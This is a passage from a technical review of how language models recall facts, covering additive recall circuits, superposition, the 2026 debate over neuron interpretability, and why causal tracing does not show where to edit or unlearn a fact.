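The last step sounds like a selection, in which the relation picks one attribute and ignores the rest. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a looser process in Pythia-2.8B, an open model of 2.8 billion weights. Their method relies on the fact that the stream is a sum. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$ at the final position and $w_t$ is the vocabulary vector for token $t$, then, apart from a rescaling,

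$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_c w_t \cdot o_c .$$

Each component contributes a single term to the answer's score. An attention head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its term can be split further into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

Some attention heads extract attributes of the subject, whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, mostly regardless of the subject. *Mixed heads* do both. Feed-forward layers at the final position also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

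Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject in "The Colosseum is in the country of" adds 3 to the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome", and that the relation adds 2 to the scores of both "Italy" and "Spain". Either contribution alone leaves a tie. The combined scores are 5 for "Italy", 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain", and a softmax over these three gives "Italy" 84%. If unlearning then cuts the subject's contribution to "Italy" from 3 to 0.5, "Italy" scores 2.5 and the model wrongly ranks "Rome" first, even though the subject and the relation both still raise the score of "Italy".

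Chughtai and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and counted a fact as recalled if the answer was among the top ten tokens. The method also measures only what a component adds directly to the final scores, so it reveals little about the early layers that prepare the subject.

### The attempt to decode the lookup

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how those early layers get from a name to its attributes. They chose athletes with two-token names who play baseball, basketball or American football, and reduced the relevant part of a trained model to five feed-forward layers. These layers take in the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and they identify the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

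A purely linear layer could not do this. For any linear function $f$ of the summed names,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

If both real players score highly for basketball, at least one of the recombined names must too. A neuron can avoid this problem by activating only when both halves of a name are present. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, m + j - 1)$, where $m$ is 1 for "Michael" and $j$ is 1 for "Jordan", outputs 1 for the full name and 0 for either half alone.

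Two experiments went against the simplest hypothesis, that many neurons work side by side, each recognising certain names and supplying everything the model knows about those athletes. If that were so, the five layers would not depend on each other, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person. To test this, the team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced the activation of each neuron in turn with its average. A neuron's effect on one fact had almost no correlation with its effect on another, except for two facts whose answers were both years.

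They next considered a two-stage process, in which early layers scramble every name into a vector nearly at right angles to all the others and later layers look up the sport. Known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones, a difference that pure scrambling would not produce. A classifier trained on the stream could also identify the sport with accuracy that rose fairly steadily from layer to layer. Under pure scrambling, the sport would not be identifiable until the lookup began. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, and the team found it extremely hard to refute.

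One neuron had a recognisable role, as it was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%, so most of the recall survived. The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. The result for Michael Jordan still matters for unlearning because it suggests that facts about one person can depend on different neurons, so removing the fact that he played basketball may not remove the year he joined the NBA.

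### Combining two facts

To complete some prompts, a model has to use one fact to find another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024) completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, consisting of 30 million *features*. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active on any one prompt. They then graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, features for Dallas raised the activity of features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely.

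The researchers checked this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They also ran a matching prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed Texas and activated California in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a model that had lost the link between Dallas and Texas might still get this prompt right.

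Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined. When the model recalled Michael Jordan's sport, features specific to him made "basketball" a more likely answer, and so did a general route activated by the word "sport". This resembles the additive account, but in a much more capable model.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are selected successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why attention moved information from one word to another, which is a large part of recall. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 Small on a task that earlier researchers had worked out, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with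 a later year. It found relevant features for large numbers, but some of the most influential ones favoured much the same end years regardless of the starting year, unlike the neurons in the earlier analysis. The features may therefore divide up the computation differently from the model itself.

Models that generate reasoning before they answer can also write down intermediate facts, which helps even when the question needs no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that such reasoning often consists of candidate answers and related facts. The researchers extracted the facts, removed anything that just restated the question, and gave the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with dummy versions. This may partly explain why reasoning recovered so many encoded facts in the experiments of Calderon and colleagues.

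### When other layers compensate

Trained models do have the kind of redundancy that can mislead a necessity test. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers one at a time and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such backups.

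They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the leading token, which can by itself hide part of a component's contribution. Suppose a late layer always halves the leading answer's score, so that 8 becomes 4. If a researcher disables a component that contributed 4 of the original 8, the late layer halves the remaining 4 to 2. The final score drops by only 2, half the component's real contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the loss. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a late feature lowered the score of "Austin" when it was the likely next word.

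Layers counteract each other in ordinary operation too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one's contribution. The effect develops during training and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where enrichment takes place.

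GPT-2 was one of the two families without this effect, and one of the two models in which Geva and colleagues had described enrichment. In most newer models, then, an attribute visible in the stream at one layer may be partly gone at the next. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove those that don't fit. They measured general text rather than factual recall, so it is unclear how much of the cancelled material is factual.

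### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran the most direct test of redundancy in recall, described in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers must process the subject for the model to give the right answer, using 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The prompts came from the collection that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, and each model answered all of its prompts correctly.

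The models complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, with "German". The researchers first froze the stream of the subject, "Angela Merkel", at some layer by copying it unchanged into all higher layers. They looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the models still answered correctly, because the subject needs no further processing after that layer.

They then looked for layers they could skip on the way there. They ran a second prompt with Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. They passed Merkel's stream directly from one layer to another and filled the layers in between with activations from the Gates prompt. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", they could skip the layers in between. They repeated this, taking the longest jump that worked each time, until they had a short list of layers, which they call a path. Finally, they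 repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early as the original one.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length (counting the initial token vectors) | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
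| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path.

These results fit early enrichment, but they complicate the idea that the final position simply reads a finished subject. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the finished stream to the later layers and took everything earlier from the Gates prompt, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, the answer also depended on information that earlier layers had passed on.

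Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is distributed across several layers, but their experiment is more direct evidence that computation is distributed. They acknowledge that a layer on a path may only convert the name into a form another layer can use, rather than supply part of the fact. Two paths can also share a layer, and that layer could be the one that holds the fact. However, the alternative paths tend to use deeper layers, which makes a single shared store less likely.

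It is also unclear whether the models ever use the alternative paths without intervention. Hochman and colleagues say the paths could be leftovers from training. Their search tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so there may be many more paths than they found. If unlearning disrupts only the usual path, the fact could still be recoverable through another.

### One direction at a time

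All of these routes lead from the subject to the attribute. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions for invented celebrities, then paired them at random so that no model could have seen the facts before. Some celebrities always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others with the description first. After training on these sentences, a model given the second half of one was no more likely to produce the correct first half than a random alternative.

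Chughtai and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to answer the reverse question. Training on "A is B" strengthens the layers that enrich A and the heads that extract B from it. Answering the reverse question requires layers that enrich B and heads that extract A, which this training doesn't strengthen. In an associative memory, the reverse direction would need a separate term, with a key that matches the description (B) and a value that makes the name (A) a more likely output.

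Later work found that the failure depends on how the model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. On reversed questions that lead from a name to a description, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama never. A modified form of training raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which also helped considerably. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are too rare for even the whole internet to cover adequately.

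Calderon and colleagues found that the reversal problem disappeared when models could pick the answer from a list, perhaps because a list lets the model work forwards. With "Oasis" among the options, the model could enrich that name and find the Boardwalk club among its attributes, without having to get from the club to the band.

Unlearning may therefore need to treat the two directions of a fact separately. A forget set that always puts the name first could weaken the model's ability to recall the description from the name, but leave its ability to recall the name from the description, if it has one, largely intact. A test that also puts the name first would then miss what remains.

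## Whether single neurons carry single concepts

If each neuron in a feed-forward layer represented one recognisable concept, an engineer could look up the neurons that a fact depends on before trying to remove that fact. For several years, much of the field thought this was impossible because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. In autumn 2026, researchers at the start-up Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that neurons are far easier to interpret than the field had thought. Even if they are right, a single fact may still depend on many neurons.

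### More concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) sets out the theory.

The theory relies on a fact about geometry. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions, their overlap (the dot product) is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $n$ vectors contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is below $n^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is less than 1, which means that a set without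 such a pair must exist, whenever

$$n < e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. For that $d$, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1 and about 10 billion with overlaps below 0.15.

Small overlaps add up when many concepts are active at once, so the theory also needs *sparsity*, meaning that each concept is relevant to only a few inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) explains the risk with five concepts in two neurons. Suppose the concepts' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the model measures the strength of each concept by taking the dot product with its direction. When only the first concept is active, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold slightly above 0.31 leaves only the right one. But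 when the first and third concepts are active together, each scores 0.19, while the second, which isn't active, scores 0.62.

How often two or more concepts are active at once depends on how rare they are. If there are five concepts, each independently active on half of all inputs, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, that falls to 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in small networks that had to pass a list of numbers through fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. The networks kept only as many numbers as there were dimensions when most of the numbers were nonzero, but kept more when most were zero, sometimes fitting five into two dimensions by arranging their directions in a pentagon.

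The pentagon also shows why the theory predicts *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. If the first direction lies along one neuron's axis, that neuron's activation is 1 for the first concept and 0.31 for the second and fifth. These three concepts may have nothing in common, because a good packing depends on which concepts rarely occur together, not on what they mean.

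The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. For example, two concepts could lie along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These directions are at right angles, so two dimensions hold both concepts without overlap, yet each neuron's activation changes with both concepts. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

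### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that involve many neurons, researchers have to find those directions before they can read anything. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to do this. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer in the original model and computes

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d z + b_d.$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ accurate. The second penalises nonzero entries in $z$, so most of them are zero on any one input. Because $z$ has many more entries than $x$, the network can give a rare concept an entry of its own. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is a *feature*, a direction in the original layer, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that feature is present.

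Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes the inability to interpret individual neurons as "a serious roadblock" to understanding language models, which is why the team built features. They worked on a very small model with a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues later traced the path from Dallas to Austin in the substitute model, which was made up of features from the same line of research.

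Larger models were harder to map. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. Features were also less specific than their labels suggested. One that seemed to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. In practical tasks such as lie detection, these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

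Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons were as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons directly to trace computations from input to output. This casts doubt on one advantage of sparse features, which were expected to let researchers explain a computation with fewer units than neurons would.

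### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata helped establish the older view. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote in 2020, described a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. That neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and others had misread this evidence.

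Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a pointed cat face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter because the V-shape account predicts them and "cats and cars" doesn't. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, because they share the V shape. Cat legs, part of the original description, fit this account less obviously.

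The evidence from retrained models is stronger. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata expected that if superposition were causing the trouble in InceptionV1, a smaller network would pack more unrelated things into each neuron. But when he trained improved versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, while neurons in the large versions covered particular kinds of car. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. In a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

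Results from early image models conflict. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The components explained the network's behaviour more completely, and people found them easier to understand. Cammarata blames architecture for much of the mess in InceptionV1, and he could say the same of AlexNet, whose architecture is old too. Results on images also may not carry over to facts. An image model that is short of capacity can merge different cars into one category, but a language model can't merge two people's birthplaces and still get both right.

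### One main job

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. The other 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can take in a gated layer. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, so the 90% figure is weaker than "90% of neurons have one meaning". If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

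The offshoots are part of what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs as training continues. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition and recursive generalisation both produce neurons that respond to varied inputs, but the mixture should be arbitrary under superposition, while under recursive generalisation each new meaning should connect to an earlier one.

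The connection between the things a neuron responds to can be hard to see. The newsletter thezvi quotes an example from the essay in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture, but the addresses, once decoded, contained "pr" words. In other cases, the connection was missed because the tool had looked only at the preceding text. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

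Examples like these suggest that earlier researchers gave up too soon. But a determined observer can find some link between almost any two things, so a high estimate of the share of "related" meanings may partly reflect effort and imagination. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the observer includes. Cammarata says that a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Considering only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

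Cammarata often contrasts his new figures with much lower ones from 2023. The automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of its one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. thezvi objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable, because the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model than Qwen3-32B. Hindustan Times reports that in GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

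With 500 neurons, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. Some of it might be due to a change of standard, because the 2023 project scored each automated explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. That is a harder test to pass than whether the neuron has one main meaning that a person can recognise.

### Predicting what a neuron does

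A better test of a description is whether it predicts something new. Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, published on 10 November, includes several tests of this kind. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

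They first tested how many neurons the model needs for each token by keeping the most strongly activated ones and setting the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that researchers can ignore most weak activations and still understand most of what the model does.

Average loss can stay almost the same even when predictions that depend on particular facts get much worse, though. Suppose the average loss is 2 per token and one token in 50 depends on an obscure fact. If the probability of each of those tokens fell by nearly two-thirds, its loss would rise by 1, but the average would rise by only 0.02, or 1%. Weak activations could therefore matter a good deal for rare facts without much effect on the average loss.

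inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short post by a pseudonymous researcher, extended this test to 23 open models. The post notes that Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left another expert, which is always on, untouched. It then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. For anyone who wants to trace a fact, the number matters more than the share, and by that measure larger models are harder to work with.

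Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does in the wider computation. They traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This method avoids some of the guesswork in Cammarata's audit because it groups inputs by how the model handles them, whether or not a person sees a connection.

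AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described each one in ordinary language. A separate model, which saw only the description, then predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because few random passages relate to a neuron's subject. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test.

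In the more demanding simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations simulated token by token from the neuron's description. These undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible restoration would undo 0.08 of that, the simulated activations would undo about 0.058. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a description that only fitted old examples.

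The 73% applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions of neurons are also most accurate in those ranges. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Neurons can look more or less coherent depending on whether researchers examine the inputs that activate them or the outputs they produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" a more likely answer. The topics are otherwise unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not reveal the connection.

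This example comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they published on 23 November as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. To read the vector that a neuron adds, they used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first estimates how the later layers will change the vector. In outline, if a neuron in layer $\ell$ has activation $m$ and output vector $v$, its estimated contribution to the score of token $t$ is

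$$m\; w_t \cdot (J_\ell\, v), \qquad J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}}{\partial x^{\ell}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $J_\ell$ is the rate at which one entry of the final stream changes with one entry of the stream at layer $\ell$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For the "John" neuron, $m$ is negative in both prompts, so the vector that points towards "John" is $-v$.

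Using this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only what a neuron adds on a particular input, so the same neuron could still add one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole. The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy values to the average in $J_\ell$, and they have developed a version that filters out much of this noise.

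Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier researchers had worried that each layer might represent concepts differently, making it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. A shared representation fits Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers often cancel part of what the previous layer added, since a layer can only cancel part of a vector by adding another that points partly the opposite way.

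Their result on facts is the most relevant to unlearning. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. (In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they apply the same approach to safety problems, including unlearning.)

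### What counts as one concept

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but thought the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. Several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

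The disagreement is partly about what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use: a unit might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a particular concept, have a short description, play one causal role in the computation, or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron's inputs are not a coherent set if they are a hacking tool and a Gospel, but the neuron seems to play one causal role, because it does the same thing for both. A short history explains the "iy" neuron's inputs, but it is harder to describe briefly what they have in common.

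The number of concepts a neuron seems to carry also depends on the method used to study it. A method designed to find distinct meanings will tend to find several where a person looking for a common theme will tend to find one. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, breaks explanations of a neuron into small conditions and groups them by meaning, and it may divide a single neuron into separate clusters for causal contexts and for uses of prepositions.

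Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on where he draws these lines, but says the exact number matters little for interpretability. He cares about why meanings share a neuron. This is a reasonable reply for the theory of superposition, since a neuron with three related meanings is still evidence against meanings being packed together arbitrarily. It is less helpful to someone who wants to switch off a neuron and needs to know everything else that will change.

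Nanda also objects that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A stricter definition would not resolve this. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but could have a completely different role when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The work on modes partly answers the objection, because Tigges and colleagues examined how neurons interact and found few distinct roles for each. But their method is most informative about strong activations and frequent roles, so it could easily miss a rare combination.

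The arguments also establish less about superposition than the essay's title suggests, because neurons can be readable even if the residual stream uses superposition. Even if most neurons have one main job, the model may represent further concepts by combinations of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If even a few per cent of those neurons add distinct concepts, their directions in the stream must overlap.

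### Readable neurons and distributed facts

Whether people can interpret a neuron is a separate question from whether a fact depends on only a few neurons. Dai and colleagues selected about four neurons per fact in BERT without needing to know what any of them represented. Shone and Dunlap could interpret the neurons involved in a fact but usually had to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong.

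As an example of the second case, suppose a model completes the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and "Paris" scores 3 points higher than the next candidate. Suppose also that 50 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead and have readable meanings such as "France", "landmark" and "capital city". Switching off any one of them reduces the lead to 2.9, so the answer stays the same. An engineer would have to switch off more than 30 before the model gave a different city. The model would then fail the test, even though the remaining neurons, a good part of the fact's support, would still raise the score of "Paris".

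All of these neurons also serve other facts. A neuron for "France" is useful for thousands of questions, and the "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts that nobody would think to protect together. A neuron can therefore carry a single concept without being specific to a single fact, so finding single-concept neurons throughout a model would not show that facts have localised storage.

When neurons are readable, the overlap between related facts can be easy to calculate. Suppose the Eiffel Tower activates four neurons equally, for "Paris landmark", "France", "tourism" and "iron structure", and the Louvre activates the first three and one for "museum". Treated as keys of length 1, the two patterns have an overlap of 0.75. The smallest change to the output matrix that deletes the Eiffel Tower's push towards "Paris" would then also remove three-quarters of the Louvre's. Sparing the Louvre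 while still deleting the Eiffel Tower's push would take a change about 1.5 times as large. An engineer could see from the labels that the Louvre belongs in the retain set, though the labels don't reduce the overlap.

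## Why finding a fact does not show where to change it

Several editing and unlearning methods first find the layers that matter most for recalling a fact and then change the weights there. But experiments since 2023 have found that those layers are often no better to edit than others. In one controlled study, unlearning worked no better on the weights that had learned the facts than on weights chosen at random. The stage of recall that an edit disrupts does seem to matter, mainly for how well the change holds up when the fact is tested in other ways.

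### Causal tracing

The best-known way to find the important layers is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to choose the layer for their ROME edits. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. This obscures the subject, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore the activation at one token and one layer to its clean value, then let the model compute everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that the answer depends on.

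Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the researchers restore activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it for a similar prompt about the Space Needle. The total effect is the difference, 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.47 (an invented figure), that activation's indirect effect would be 0.469, about half the total.

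Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 of those points, at layer 15 of 48. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

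A restored stream might carry only the subject's identity, with later layers supplying the city. To test this, the researchers restored the stream at one layer while holding the later feed-forward outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then had little effect, but restoring a higher one had almost as much effect as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this difference. The middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to turn the subject's name into facts about it.

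These results made middle feed-forward layers the standard place to edit facts, and researchers still choose layers this way. For instance, *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of edited facts in Google's Gemma-2-2B, reproduced the traces and chose layers 3 to 10.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful ROME edit at one layer does not show that the old answer came from that layer.

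### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Tracing results vary widely between facts, which the averages don't show. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing finds the best place to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with strong tracing effects there than for other facts.

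They used ROME to give each fact a new, false answer, repeating the edit separately at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, their *rewrite score* is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

A score of 1 means the model has become certain of the new answer. For each layer, they compared this score with the share of the total effect that tracing recovered by restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers.

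The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The researchers then tried to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. $R^2$ was 0.947 using the choice of layer alone, 0.016 using the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 using both.

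The first of these figures is probably weaker evidence about editing than it appears. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is likely to be the gap between the last layer and the rest. Scores this high also left little variation for tracing to explain, so Hase and colleagues' other measures are more informative. The choice of layer explained much less of how well an edit carried over to paraphrases ($R^2$ of 0.279). This left tracing much more to explain, but adding the tracing results raised $R^2$ only to 0.303.

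Knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing it than with replacing it, so the researchers also tried other kinds of edit. One lowered the probability of the true answer. Another, called *fact forcing*, trained the model to give the true answer even when noise was added to the subject, as in causal tracing. They made these edits with ROME and three other methods, including ordinary further training limited to five neighbouring layers.

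| Aim of the edit | Method | $R^2$ from layer alone | $R^2$ from layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the answer | ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 |
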